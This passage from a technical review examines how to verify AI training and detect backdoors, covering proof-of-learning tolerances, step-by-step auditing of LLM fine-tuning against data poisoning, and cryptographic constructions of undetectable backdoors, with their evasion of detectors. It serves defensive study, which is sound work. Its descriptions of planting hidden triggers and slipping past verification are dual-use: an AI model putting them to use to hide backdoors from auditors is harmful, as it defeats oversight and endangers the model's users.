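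Repeating the training in shorter segments keeps the error manageable. When the trainer saved one checkpoint per epoch, as many trainers already do, the error over a segment was lower than the 0.569 for a whole run with deterministic settings. Those settings slowed training, lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point, and did not reduce the error for a ResNet-50. The learning rate had little effect on the error until it reached 1, which is high enough to make training unstable.

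Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, used a stricter measure. They repeated segments of 50 steps in three kinds of small network, with at most about 500,000 weights, and divided each error by the distance the weights had moved during that segment. Each verifier first trained its own network, repeated segments of that run, and set the tolerance at ten times the largest error. For the convolutional network, the tolerances ranged from 0.05 to 0.84, so the largest error a verifier found when repeating its own training varied from 0.5% to 8.4% of the movement across runs.

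Even with a tenfold margin, the check rejected 3% of honest runs of the convolutional network, so some honest segments had errors more than ten times the largest that the verifier had measured. These false alarms disappeared in two follow-up experiments in which the verifiers trained new networks of their own. Evidently, a verifier who calibrates on a single run can misjudge the noise.

Srivastava and colleagues isolated the effect of the type of GPU. With deterministic settings, they got identical weights every time they repeated a run on the same type of GPU. Changing the type of GPU moved the final weights by 1.1 in the Euclidean norm, averaged over ten pairs of models, and the networks' outputs by 0.26. Changing the order of the data moved the weights by 133.2 and the outputs by 5.3. The effect of the GPU was therefore about 120 times smaller than that of data order in the weights, but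 only about 20 times smaller in the outputs.

These results are hard to reconcile with the earlier study's 0.955, since 1.1 is less than 1% of 133.2. The networks, chips and software all differed, and the published figures aren't enough to separate their effects. A tolerance that a verifier measures in one set-up could therefore be a hundred times too large or too small in another.

### Why a single fixed tolerance fails

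*"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) soon found that a dishonest trainer could exploit a loose tolerance to get a false log accepted. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), who included most of the original protocol's designers, found the same in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*. They argued that the earlier results depended on favourable settings, such as long segments, but that the underlying weakness was worse than Zhang's team had thought.

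Fang and colleagues trace part of the problem to the assumption that noise is the same at every step. A fixed tolerance has to be wide enough for the noisiest step, so it is too wide for all the others. If errors in honest training range from 0.001 at quiet steps to 0.05 at noisy ones, a tolerance of 0.05 is 50 times the error at a quiet step.

Fang and colleagues propose a separate tolerance for each step, which can depend on the current weights and settings. They prove that for any share of honest steps the verifier wants to accept, there is a smallest sufficient tolerance. For any limit on the share of false steps accepted, there is also a largest permissible tolerance, provided that a probability distribution can describe the false steps. These requirements can conflict. For example, if accepting 99% of honest steps takes a tolerance of at least 0.05, and rejecting 99% of false ones takes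 a tolerance of at most 0.03, no tolerance achieves both. The proofs don't show how to calculate either bound, and they call constructing the best tolerance an open problem.

In practice, they suggest scaling the tolerance with the size of the update. The verifier compares the logged update with the repeated one and requires the distance between them to be less than α times the length of the shorter one. This also limits the angle between the two updates, to 60 degrees with α = 1 and just under 6 degrees with α = 0.1. The limit on direction is useful because an update that points the wrong way works against the training objective, whereas noise between honest runs should leave the general direction intact. With α = 1, this rule stopped every attack on the protocol that they tested. But it still accepts an error nearly as large as the update, and none of those attacks was an attempt to hide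 a backdoor.

The protocol in *TAO* (2025) gives each kind of operation inside a network its own tolerance, which combines guaranteed bounds on rounding error with percentiles of measured errors. If two parties disagree about a result, they narrow the dispute to a single operation and check that one.

### Which segments to repeat

The rule for choosing which segments to repeat was a second weakness. Repeating only the largest updates saves computation, but Fang and colleagues point out that successfully checking those updates verifies the rest of the run only if any fault elsewhere would also show up in them. Nobody knows how to choose a subset of updates with that property.

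Nguyen and colleagues choose segments at random instead. The trainer publishes a hash that commits to the checkpoints before a random draw selects the segments to repeat. If a trainer has falsified a share *s* of the segments, the chance that *m* draws miss them all is at most (1 − *s*)^*m*. With 10% falsified, that chance is up to 35% for ten draws and below 5% for 29. The bound holds only if the trainer can't see any draws before committing the whole run.

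The three kinds of misconduct tested all affected many segments. The check rejected every run in which the trainer had corrupted the labels or images of at least 10% of the training examples, because the corrupted examples altered every segment. Combined with a statistical screening of the gradients, it wrongly rejected 4.4% of honest runs of the convolutional network and no honest runs of the other two kinds of network. Repeating the drawn segments took less than 1.5 seconds, but the verifier's own reference run brought the total time to between 1.5 and 2.3 times that of retraining.

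An attacker may need to tamper with only one segment of the training run to plant a backdoor. Nguyen and colleagues put the chance that a verifier's random sample includes that segment at between 1.5% and 12% in their experiments. The 12% is for a sample of ten from the 83 segments of the convolutional network's run. To be certain of including the segment, the verifier has to repeat all of them, which takes as much computation as the original training. If all the checkpoints are available, many machines could repeat different segments at the same time.

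The verifier must also check that the segments fit together, because an attacker could otherwise edit the weights between two segments, or after the last one, and every segment would still repeat correctly. The verifier can use hashes to confirm that each segment starts from exactly the weights with which the previous one ended, and that the last one ends with the released model. Any edit must then show up as reproduction error within a segment, where the tolerance applies. Nguyen and colleagues describe this check but leave it for a full implementation.

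### Controlling the rounding

If the trainer and the verifier could get exactly the same weights, they could compare hashes and would not need a tolerance. Srivastava and colleagues achieve this across different types of GPU. The trainer computes with 64-bit numbers and rounds each layer's output to 32 bits, both when the network processes a batch and when it computes the gradients. Differences between chips begin in the last digits of the 64-bit numbers, so rounding usually erases them.

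The exceptions are values close to the midpoint between two neighbouring 32-bit numbers. For example, if both parties round to two decimal places, and the trainer's chip gives 1.23502 while the auditor's gives 1.23498, the trainer gets 1.24 and the auditor gets 1.23. The trainer therefore records that it rounded up, and the auditor rounds up too.

The auditor can't copy every rounding decision. If the trainer gets 1.23001 and rounds down to 1.23, an auditor who gets 1.22999 has to round up to match, because rounding down would give 1.22. The trainer therefore writes "ignore" in the log whenever a value lies close to a number that the coarser format can store. The method works as long as the chips' results differ by less than the gap between neighbouring numbers, and by less than twice the distance within which the trainer writes "ignore".

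Srivastava and colleagues tested this on two models: a ResNet-50 with 23 million weights, trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, and the language model GPT-2, with 117 million weights, fine-tuned on Shakespeare. The trainer and the auditor ended with identical weights for every pairing of three types of Nvidia GPU. Rounding without sharing the rounding decisions did not stop the runs from diverging. The researchers also had to replace part of the random number generation in GPT-2, because the same seed produced different numbers on different GPUs when the software requested more than about 40,000 at a time.

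Disputes are also easy to settle when repeating the training gives identical weights. Both parties hash their checkpoints and arrange the hashes in a tree, in which each entry is the hash of the two below it. If the top entries differ, the parties compare entries further down, halving the range each time, so they can find the first disagreement among 1,000 checkpoints in about ten comparisons. A judge then has to repeat only the training between that checkpoint and the one before it.

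The main cost is storage:

| | ResNet-50 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding decisions logged per step | about 456 million | about 92 million |
| Compressed log per step | 96 MB | 20 MB |
| Decisions the auditor had to correct per step | about 25 | about 21 |
| Time per step: no rounding, trainer, auditor | 24 s, 28 s, 31 s | 8 s, 11 s, 13.5 s |

At this rate, the log for all 100 epochs of the ResNet-50 would take up about 7.5 terabytes. Nearly all of it is unnecessary, since the auditor corrects only about 25 of 456 million decisions per step, but the trainer can't predict which ones will need correcting. Coarser rounding reduces the number of corrections, and when Srivastava and colleagues kept 27 bits or fewer, the auditor made none. The coarser rounding did not change the models' performance, but it lengthened training.

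Cryptographic proofs of correct training would remove the need to trust an auditor, but they are far slower than repeating the training. Srivastava and colleagues compare their method with a 2024 proof system that needs 22 minutes for one training step of a simplified VGG-11 with 16 images, while theirs takes 6 seconds. But their auditor must see the weights and the training data, and they have not adapted the method to training spread across many machines, which is how companies train large models.

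A dishonest trainer also has some freedom in the rounding decisions that the auditor copies. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this freedom is too limited to plant a backdoor of the trainer's choice, because the trainer must still use the agreed data and settings and controls only a few decisions per step. But 25 decisions per step is about two million over 78,000 steps. Each one changes a single intermediate value very slightly, so the argument may well be right, but they did not test it and call for further research.

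Trainers don't need the rounding log if they make training deterministic, as Donaghy and colleagues did at about five times the usual cost. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind trained Gemini 1 on fully deterministic infrastructure.

*Hawkeye* instead leaves the trainer's software unchanged. The auditor imitates the trainer's GPU on an ordinary processor and needs to know only which GPU it was. The researchers worked out how each chip adds and rounds by feeding chosen numbers into its matrix-multiplication units. Nvidia's Ampere chips, for example, add 16 products in two groups of eight, while its Hopper chips add all 16 at once. The imitation matched the chips exactly in 100,000 random multiplications of 16 × 16 matrices. The researchers have not yet used it to train a complete model, and convolutions and attention will need further work.

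### Proof-of-Training-Steps

All these protocols require a lot of computation for large language models, and a verifier who waits until training ends may discover the tampering only after the trainer has used the whole budget. *Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking during training instead, one step at a time. Its protocol, Proof-of-Training-Steps, is designed to detect a trainer who declares clean data but secretly trains on poisoned examples.

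The trainer and the auditor start each step with the same weights. The trainer performs the step and reports the new weights, the batch and the settings. The auditor repeats the step but updates only the last layers. In the simplest version, the auditor updates only the final layer, which turns the model's internal features into scores for the next word. The auditor then measures the Euclidean distance between the two versions of the updated layers and rejects the step if the distance exceeds the tolerance.

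Within a single step, all the updates depend on the old weights, so the auditor can compute the last layer's update alone without distorting the comparison. This no longer holds over several steps, because the trainer's earlier layers change and the auditor's don't. Seddik and colleagues found that detection got worse as they increased the number of steps between checks from one to four.

The shortcut also explains the claimed speed. Training a network on a batch involves a forward pass, which computes the outputs, and a backward pass, which computes the gradients and usually takes about twice as long. An auditor who needs gradients only for the last layers skips most of the backward pass, so a check can take as little as a third of the time of a training step. Seddik and colleagues report a threefold speedup in their summary, but in their results section they say it is "sometimes" that large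 and give one example, the model Falcon3-1B. Checking every step would still add at least a third to the computing time of training.

The auditor sets the tolerance by repeating honest training several times with different randomness and taking a quantile of the resulting distances. This adapts to the actual noise but causes some false alarms. If the tolerance is the 99th percentile, about one honest step in 100 will fail, or ten in a run of 1,000 steps. An auditor who checks every step needs a much higher percentile, and estimating that reliably takes many repetitions.

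### What the tests of single steps found

Seddik and colleagues fine-tuned four language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights. One attack aimed to make the model refuse harmless requests that contain a trigger, and the other aimed to make it comply with harmful requests. The table gives the results for the refusal attack when 10% or 25% of the examples in a batch were poisoned. The last column gives the approximate share of poisoned examples at which the distance in the final layer began to rise clearly above the honest level.

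| Model | Refusals with trigger, 10% and 25% poisoned | Refusals without trigger, 10% and 25% poisoned | Poisoning visible in the final layer from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 56.4%, 88.1% | 7.7%, 32.0% | 50% |
| Falcon3-1B | 42.7%, 69.8% | 11.3%, 14.5% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 15.7%, 69.3% | 5.6%, 22.3% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.5%, 84.1% | 8.7%, 46.4% | 10% |

Checking the final layer alone was least effective at detecting poisoning in Llama, the model on which the attack worked best. With a quarter of the batch poisoned, the attack succeeded 88.1% of the time, but the distance had not yet risen clearly. Repeating the training for up to five more layers made the poisoning detectable when less of the batch was poisoned. For Falcon, adding 3.7% of the model's weights to the check markedly improved detection.

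Many of these attacks would have been noticeable without comparing weights. Clean models refused at most 2.4% of harmless requests without the trigger, while the poisoned ones refused between 5.6% and 46.4% at these two poisoning rates. The attack meant to make models comply with harmful requests barely depended on its trigger. With 75% of the batch poisoned, Llama complied with 58.9% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and 56.5% of those that didn't. The experiments therefore measure how well the protocol detects poisoned batches more than how well it detects well-hidden backdoors.

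Hidden extra steps were easier to detect. When the trainer reported one step but secretly took three more on poisoned data, the distance was over three times that for a single poisoned step. This distance hardly depended on how much of the data was poisoned, which suggests that the auditor was mostly detecting the additional training rather than the poison.

Seddik and colleagues report all these results as ratios of the attacker's distance from the auditor to an honest trainer's distance from the auditor. They give no detection or false-alarm rates. A ratio can't replace these, because a ratio of 2 is strong evidence if honest distances vary by 1% but weak evidence if they routinely vary by a factor of three. The protocol also assumes that both parties use the same hardware, so its tolerance doesn't have to cover differences between chips. It is largely incompatible with LoRA, a popular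 fine-tuning method that leaves the layers in question unchanged. It hasn't been tested on larger models or on training from scratch.

Every attack in these experiments poisoned the data. A poisoned batch changes the gradients throughout the network, and these attacks did not limit the size of the resulting change to the weights. Someone who edits the weights directly, as Garg and colleagues did, can limit the size of the change and choose which layers to alter. Dumford and Scheirer edited only the first layer of a face recognition network, and comparing the last layers would not measure that change.

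## Backdoors proved hard to find in the weights

A verifier who lacks the data or computing power to repeat the training can examine only the finished weights. For years, researchers have published detectors, and others have then designed attacks that evade them. Cryptographers have tried to prove that no detector can work, but their proofs cover only certain kinds of network and rely on particular definitions of a clean model.

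### Detection as a guessing game

The proofs treat detection as a game. A referee flips a coin to decide whether to give the tester a clean model or a backdoored one. The tester sees every weight, knows how the attack works and may run any experiment on the model, but doesn't know the trigger or the attacker's random choices. The tester then guesses which kind of model the referee gave them.

The tester's advantage is twice the probability of a correct guess, minus one. It is 0 for a tester who guesses at random, 0.12 for one who is right 56% of the time and 1 for one who is always right. It also equals the share of backdoored models flagged minus the share of clean models flagged. White-box undetectability means the advantage stays close to zero for every test of a given kind.

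Computational hiding rules out detection by efficient tests, whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. A slow exhaustive search might still find the backdoor, and the proof depends on an unproven assumption that some mathematical problem is hard. Statistical hiding rules out detection by any test, however long it runs, because it requires the weights of clean and backdoored models to have almost the same probability distribution. The total variation distance between the two distributions equals the largest advantage any tester can achieve in telling them apart.

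The result also depends on which clean models the referee hands out. A proof that nobody can tell backdoored models from one population of clean models doesn't rule out that a tester could tell them from a different population.

### Random features with a secret key

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays another company to train a loan classifier. The company could later sell applicants a tiny change to their application that guarantees approval.

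Their first construction works on any classifier. It adds a routine that checks whether one part of the input is a valid digital signature of the rest and, if it is, overrides the classifier's output. Without the secret signing key, nobody can efficiently find an input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. This hides the backdoor from testers who only submit inputs and observe outputs, but the construction is not designed to hide the routine from someone who reads the network.

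For white-box hiding, Goldwasser and colleagues turned to random Fourier features, a simple method that passes the input through random cosine functions. Each feature is

cos(2π(g · x + b))

where x is the input, g is a list of random numbers from a bell curve, b is a random shift and g · x is the sum of the products of matching entries. Training adjusts only the weights that combine the features into a score, and the sign of the score is the classifier's answer. The numbers in g never change.

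The attacker picks a secret key and draws every g so that its product with the key is close to a half-integer, such as 0.5 or 2.5. Adding the key to an input then reverses the sign of every cosine feature, and therefore of the score. For example, if g · x + b is 0.1, the feature is 0.81, and if the key adds 2.5, the feature becomes −0.81.

To find this backdoor, a tester would have to notice that the lists g bunch into evenly spaced bands along one unknown direction. Detecting such bands is a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors. An efficient solution would also solve problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Much of the cryptography meant to resist quantum computers relies on those lattice problems being hard.

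The attacker runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. However, the construction requires a network with one hidden layer that training never changes. Goldwasser and colleagues' other white-box construction, for a single layer of random ReLU units, has the same restriction. They left open whether such backdoors would survive if gradient descent then adjusted all the weights, as it does in most networks.

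The key is also easy to steal, because anyone who sees the same input with and without it can subtract one from the other and reuse the difference. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that an attacker without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples for the cosine network that are even stronger than those the key provides.

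Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the cosine version with two ordinary Python libraries. With 64 input numbers, 1,200 features and a key that changes 10 of those numbers, the backdoored model's accuracy on unaltered inputs was 68.8%, compared with 68.4% for a clean model. The key changed the answer on 86.9% of inputs, while a random fake key did so on 48.9%, which is about chance. When they made the products cluster more tightly around half-integers, the real key changed the answer on 99.8% to 99.9% of inputs.

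Collins and colleagues ran six statistical tests, and none found a significant difference between the clean and backdoored models. This is weak evidence that the backdoors are hidden, because the three tests on the weights check for general departures from randomness, not for bands along a hidden direction. They also ran the tests on pairs of clean models, but that can show only that the tests rarely raise false alarms. They do not claim that their models, which have at most 128 inputs, are large enough for the underlying problem to be hard. Their experiment does show that planting such a backdoor takes no special cryptographic software.

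Bogdanov and colleagues describe a 2024 construction by Kalavasis and colleagues that extends white-box hiding to some deep networks and language models. It relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that nobody can tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that compute the same thing. It is far too slow for practical use. Its hiding guarantee also compares backdoored models only with clean models that contain scrambled circuits, which ordinary training would not produce. A verifier who repeated ordinary training would therefore presumably reject both the clean and the backdoored models, although Bogdanov and colleagues don't discuss this case.

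### A hidden direction in a trained classifier

Random features have a known distribution, but a trained network is just one fixed set of weights. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, get around this by adding dither to the weights. Their attack alters the fully connected layers at the end of an image classifier, and they compare two versions of the weights w that lead into each altered neuron:

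Clean reference: w + η

Backdoored: w + η + ξs

Here η is the dither, independent Gaussian noise with variance τ² in every entry. The secret direction s is a unit vector with only k non-zero entries, and all the altered neurons in a layer share it. The number ξ varies from neuron to neuron with variance σ². The trigger pushes the network's features along s, which raises the score of the attacker's class more than the scores of the other classes.

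Suppose a tester knows the original weights. Subtracting w and dividing by τ leaves one sample y per altered neuron, and the tester has to choose between two hypotheses:

H₀: y ~ N(0, I)

H₁: y ~ N(0, I + θssᵀ), with θ = σ²/τ²

Under H₀, the samples have variance 1 in every direction. Under H₁, their variance along s is 1 + θ. Deciding between these hypotheses without knowing s is the detection version of sparse principal component analysis (Sparse PCA).

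Anyone who knew s could simply measure the variance along it. In the ResNet-18 that Choudhary and colleagues attacked, s has 22 non-zero entries out of 512, so there are more than 10³⁸ possible sets of positions. Some methods are faster than trying them all, but researchers believe that no efficient method works if s has d entries, at most √d of them are non-zero, and θ is well below k√(log d / t), where k is the number of non-zero entries and t is the number of samples. They base this on the planted clique conjecture, that it is hard to detect a modest group of mutually connected points hidden in a large random network.

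The proof shows that a good backdoor detector could be used to solve Sparse PCA. Given samples from an unknown hypothesis, someone could multiply them by τ, add the trained weights and run the detector on the resulting network. The network has exactly the distribution of the clean reference if the samples come from H₀ and of the backdoored model if they come from H₁, so the detector would distinguish the hypotheses with the same advantage. For networks with several altered layers, the proof replaces one layer at a time and adds up the advantages.

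Choudhary and colleagues also have to show that the dithered reference is clean. They argue that a model is clean if it gives the same answers as a clean one, so a sound detector must accept it. The top class can't change if the dither moves every class score by less than half the margin. In their tests, the dithered and original networks agreed on 97.17% to 99.97% of inputs.

The theorem guarantees only that the tester's advantage approaches zero as the layers become wider. It gives no rate, so it sets no numerical limit on the advantage for a layer with 512 inputs.

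### Results on nine image classifiers

Choudhary and colleagues attacked three networks on each of three sets of images: CIFAR-10, house numbers (SVHN) and 43 kinds of traffic sign (GTSRB). The figures are averages over ten attempts. The last column shows how often the same trigger produced the attacker's class in the dithered reference, which has no backdoor.

| Data and network | Clean accuracy, before and after | Attack success rate | Same trigger, no backdoor |
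|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 80.2%, 74.1% | 99.5% | 0.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 86.8%, 78.3% | 93.5% | 1.8% |
| CIFAR-10, Vision Transformer | 97.5%, 97.3% | 99.6% | 18.8% |
| SVHN, small convolutional network | 91.1%, 85.2% | 75.5% | 29.0% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 94.3%, 85.2% | 80.4% | 0.9% |
| SVHN, Vision Transformer | 96.9%, 95.5% | 95.5% | 0.4% |
| GTSRB, small convolutional network | 88.7%, 80.8% | 75.0% | 12.4% |
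| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 94.4%, 87.4% | 60.8% | 2.8% |
| GTSRB, Vision Transformer | 98.0%, 97.6% | 70.8% | 1.2% |

The attack worked best on the Vision Transformer, which lost at most 1.4 percentage points of accuracy, while the other two networks lost 5.9 to 9.1 points. On traffic signs, the success rate varied widely between attempts, with standard deviations of 24 to 29 points.

Three published detectors had a mean advantage of 0.12 at telling the backdoored models from the dithered ones. FeatureRE classified nearly all models of a given type the same way and averaged 0.01. Neural Cleanse averaged 0.14, but in four of the nine settings it flagged more clean models than backdoored ones. Choudhary and colleagues used the absolute difference between the rates at which backdoored and clean models were flagged, with only ten models of each kind per setting, so a detector that flagged a third of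 all models at random would score about 0.17. UNICORN did best, averaging 0.21. It flagged 90% of the backdoored ResNet-18 models trained on house numbers and 40% of the clean ones.

Fine-tuning did not reliably remove the backdoor. Choudhary and colleagues retrained the altered layers on a few hundred clean images for 20 rounds. The attack success rate fell from 80.4% to 3.1% for ResNet-18 on house numbers, but on CIFAR-10 it stayed above 99% for the small convolutional network and the Vision Transformer. Accuracy recovered quickly in most cases, so a user might wrongly conclude that the model was safe.

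### Whether the theorem covers these models

The accuracy figures are hard to reconcile with undetectability, because the theorem covers every efficient test, including measuring accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the dithered ResNet-18 scored 86.8% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, while the backdoored one scored 78.3%, with a standard deviation of 4.3. If these scores roughly follow bell curves, flagging every model below 85% would catch about 94% of the backdoored models and almost no clean ones, an advantage of about 0.94. This estimate is inferred from the published averages, and the same test would do much worse on the Vision Transformer, where the gap is only 0.2 points.

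The attack's settings suggest the same problem. For ResNet-18, Choudhary and colleagues report values of θ between 419 and 1,164 times k. With ten altered neurons and 512 inputs, θ should be well below about 0.8 times k to fall in the range where Sparse PCA is thought to be hard. They note that θ doesn't grow faster than k from one network to another, which they call compatible with the theorem. The theorem is about ever wider layers, so no single network can contradict it, but the reported values don't place the tested models in the hard range.

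A tester with the original weights could probably find these backdoors easily. In a list of 512 weights, the dither has a squared length of about 512τ². The planted part has an average squared length of θτ², which is 18 to 50 times that of the dither for this ResNet-18. After subtracting the original weights, the tester would find that most of the ten differences lay close to one line. The three detectors look for a trigger without using the original weights, so they did not make this comparison.

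An attacker who increases θ makes the trigger more reliable but easier to detect. More dither would hide it better, but too much changes the classifier's answers, so the reference no longer counts as clean. The experiments don't show whether a backdoor in networks of this size can be both strong enough to work and weak enough for the proof to apply.

The choice of direction may also help the tester. The hardness assumption is about a randomly drawn direction, but the experiments used a variant that derives the direction from the network's response to an optimised trigger. Choudhary and colleagues argue that starting the optimisation from different random points leads to different directions. If the directions turned out to be similar, a tester could repeat the optimisation and check the directions it produced.

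### Hiding from every possible test

Bogdanov and colleagues prove statistical hiding, which holds however much computing power the tester has. Their networks have the form F(x) = h(Ax). The first layer, A, is an m × n matrix of numbers drawn independently from a bell curve, and training never changes it. Because m is much smaller than n, A compresses the input. The remaining layers, h, can be deep and trained in any way, as long as they don't stretch or shrink distances too much. The inputs have to be whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values.

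The key z to this backdoor is a list of +1s and −1s. Adding it to any input leaves the network's output almost unchanged, so the attacker can produce two different inputs with nearly the same output. Unusually for a backdoor, it doesn't let the attacker choose a label. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that someone could use such pairs of inputs to cause false alarms or missed detections, or, more benignly, to prove who trained a model.

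The simplest case has one row. There are about a million ways to put a plus or a minus in front of each of 20 random numbers from a bell curve, and the best one typically brings the sum to within about 0.00001 of zero. A computer can try every combination for 20 numbers but not for several hundred. An attacker avoids the search by choosing the signs first and then drawing numbers that nearly cancel with those signs.

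The matrix looks ordinary because a truly random matrix also has many keys of this kind, even though nobody can find them efficiently. The attacker's method favours matrices with more keys, producing a matrix with N keys with probability proportional to N times its probability under the honest distribution. If every matrix had the same number of keys, the two distributions would be identical. The number varies, but Bogdanov and colleagues prove that it varies very little when m is much smaller than n.

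Their main theorem makes two statements, given here without constants and logarithmic factors:

- The total variation distance between honest and backdoored models is at most about √(m/n).
- The strength of the backdoor is at least about 2^(n/m) / (β√(nm)).

The strength is how many times closer together the attacker can bring the outputs for two inputs than anyone without the key can efficiently bring them. The number β measures how unevenly the later layers stretch distances. The first statement needs no hardness assumption, but the second does, because anyone with unlimited computing power could search for the key.

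Forcing each row to cancel with the key leaves a slight trace in the weights, because it makes the sum of all the squared entries a little smaller on average. A tester who adds up the squares gains an advantage of roughly √(m/n). Bogdanov and colleagues built a demonstration on small pictures of clothing, with a first layer of 256 rows and 784 columns. At that size, the test would have an advantage of about 0.16. A tester who could examine 100 such models with independently planted matrices would be right about 98% of the time. Both figures are estimates derived from the proof, not measurements.

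At this size, the theorem also doesn't guarantee a useful backdoor. With β at its smallest value of 1, the formula gives a strength of about 0.02, but the attacker gains nothing unless the strength is above 1. A first layer that compresses much more would make the backdoor both stronger and better hidden.

The measured backdoors were far stronger than the theorem requires. For matrices with 100 columns and 10 to 30 rows, the attacker's key produced a result of length 1.6 to 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. The best key found by three other algorithms gave a length of 0.03 to 0.13, hundreds of millions of times larger. But Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that the planted values are too small for the proof of statistical hiding to apply, though they think it plausible that efficient tests would still fail to detect the backdoor.

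### What a verifier gains by retraining

Knowing the original weights, w, doesn't help the tester in Choudhary and colleagues' game, because the proof holds even if the tester knows them. The tester still has to accept the dithered model, w + η, and reject the backdoored one, w + η + ξs. A verifier who repeats the training doesn't have to tell these models apart. Honest training produces w, perhaps with some run-to-run noise, but adds no deliberate dither, so the verifier can reject both. Choudhary and colleagues don't discuss this case, but their theorem doesn't cover it.

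Repeating the training exactly would expose any dither, but a check that tolerates small differences might miss a small one. Measuring the reproduction error layer by layer would probably help, since the attack changes only the last layers, while noise from an honest repetition should affect the whole network. The proof would apply directly to honest repetitions only if their noise had the same distribution as the dither, independent and equally large in every entry.

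An attacker could try to justify the dither by declaring it part of the recipe, for instance to protect against backdoors that compression switches on. The verifier could then require the dither to come from a declared seed and a standard generator, recompute it and subtract it. Any planted part would remain after the subtraction.

Retraining doesn't detect the backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues or Bogdanov and colleagues if the verifier starts from the trainer's random numbers. Bogdanov and colleagues stress that their training differs from honest training only in the source of the first layer's random numbers. A verifier who loads the reported starting weights and repeats every step will therefore get the same backdoored model, with a matching hash if the arithmetic is deterministic. The reproduction error can be zero, so a stricter tolerance doesn't help. The starting weights should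 also pass Proof-of-Learning's randomness check nearly as often as an honest trainer's would, since the theorem covers every statistical test.

### Random numbers that the trainer doesn't choose

Goldwasser and colleagues list three ways to secure the random numbers. The verifier can supply them, the trainer can prove that they came from the right distribution, or several servers can generate them jointly, which works if at least one is honest.

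The first option should block the construction of Bogdanov and colleagues, in which the attacker draws the matrix and the key together. If the verifier fixes the matrix, the attacker has to find a key for it, which is the problem they assume to be hard. This conclusion is an inference from how the construction works, and it rests on the same assumption as the backdoor's strength. If someone found an efficient way to compute keys, fixing the matrix would no longer help, but anyone could then exploit an honest model too.

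Checking compliance would take little computation in this case, because the first layer never changes and the verifier can compare it directly with the matrix it supplied, without repeating any training. The verifier should supply either the numbers themselves or a seed with a precisely specified generator.

A seed chosen by the trainer is probably adequate if it feeds a standard cryptographic generator. Even if the trainer tried many seeds, each would produce a matrix for which finding a key is hard. The trainer must not also choose the generator, because a generator can contain its own backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of Dual EC DRBG, a standardised random number generator that turned out to have a backdoor.

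These measures have to be in place before training starts, so they can't rule out a backdoor in a model already trained with unverified random numbers. They also don't stop a backdoor in the training data or Choudhary and colleagues' attack, which changes the weights after training. Goldwasser and colleagues consider the measures suitable when the client specifies the training and the other company only supplies computing power. When the client also relies on that company's expertise to design the training, they consider the problem considerably harder and leave it open.

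## Finding planted triggers by reading weight differences

Backdoors proven hard to find rely on special constructions. Most attackers instead train on poisoned data or edit some of the weights, and these changes usually leave a pattern. Researchers first looked for this pattern in the finished weights alone, and later in the difference between a suspect model's weights and a trusted model's.

### Outlying rows and linear classifiers

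In *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021), Fields, Samragh and colleagues found that in a classifier's last layer, the row of weights for the attacker's target class tends to have an unusually high average. Each training example adds a multiple of its features to the row for its own class and subtracts multiples from the other rows. Poisoned examples come from every class but all carry the target label, so they add features from every class to the target row. In most image classifiers these features are never negative, so the additions raise the row's average.

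The test averages the weights in each class's row, then divides the gap between the two highest averages by the gap between the highest and the lowest. If four classes have averages of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.07, the result is 0.04 / 0.06, or 0.67. Fields and colleagues tried it on 502 clean and 174 backdoored models from TrojAI. When the trigger was a coloured polygon, a threshold of 0.38 missed 2% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. Triggers that recoloured the whole picture, as a photo filter does, were harder to detect. For these, a threshold that wrongly flagged 9% of clean models missed 16% of the backdoored ones according to the paper's tabulated results, but 2% according to its text.

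This test needs no data or reference model, but it relies on a side effect of training on poisoned examples. Someone who edits the weights directly could probably plant a backdoor without raising the average of any row.

*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found that backdoored models do not reliably have larger weights than clean ones, although one might expect them to because they must react strongly to a small trigger. On one set of image classifiers, the average norm of the weight matrices distinguished backdoored models from clean ones no better than chance. A classifier that used the norm of each matrix separately was right 64% of the time, so the weights did contain some evidence that the average did not show.

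Huster and colleagues then trained a linear classifier on the weights of many models already labelled clean or backdoored. The classifier selects the 25 most informative blocks of weights, then the 1,000 most informative weights within them. They also subtracted a common reference model and rescaled each block. The table compares the AUC of this method with that of a method that computes summary statistics of the weights, as reported by Reese and colleagues, and with that of the best rival entry in each TrojAI round. AUC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

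| TrojAI round | Weight statistics | Linear classifier | Best rival of the linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13, object detection | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14, reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15, question answering | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16, reinforcement learning | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

In round 13, the test models had different triggers from the models available for training, and the linear classifier did little better than chance. This is a serious weakness because a real attacker has no reason to use a trigger that the defender has already collected. The method also needs about 50 labelled models of the same design to work well.

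The method also had trouble with networks trained from random weights, because their neurons end up in an arbitrary order, so the same position in two networks can hold unrelated weights. Sorting the weights in each block by size mostly solved this, raising the AUC from 0.44 to 0.90 for one group of vision transformers. But sorting discards each weight's position, and it slightly reduced accuracy on models fine-tuned from a common ancestor, whose neurons were already aligned.

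### How weight analysis weakens with scale
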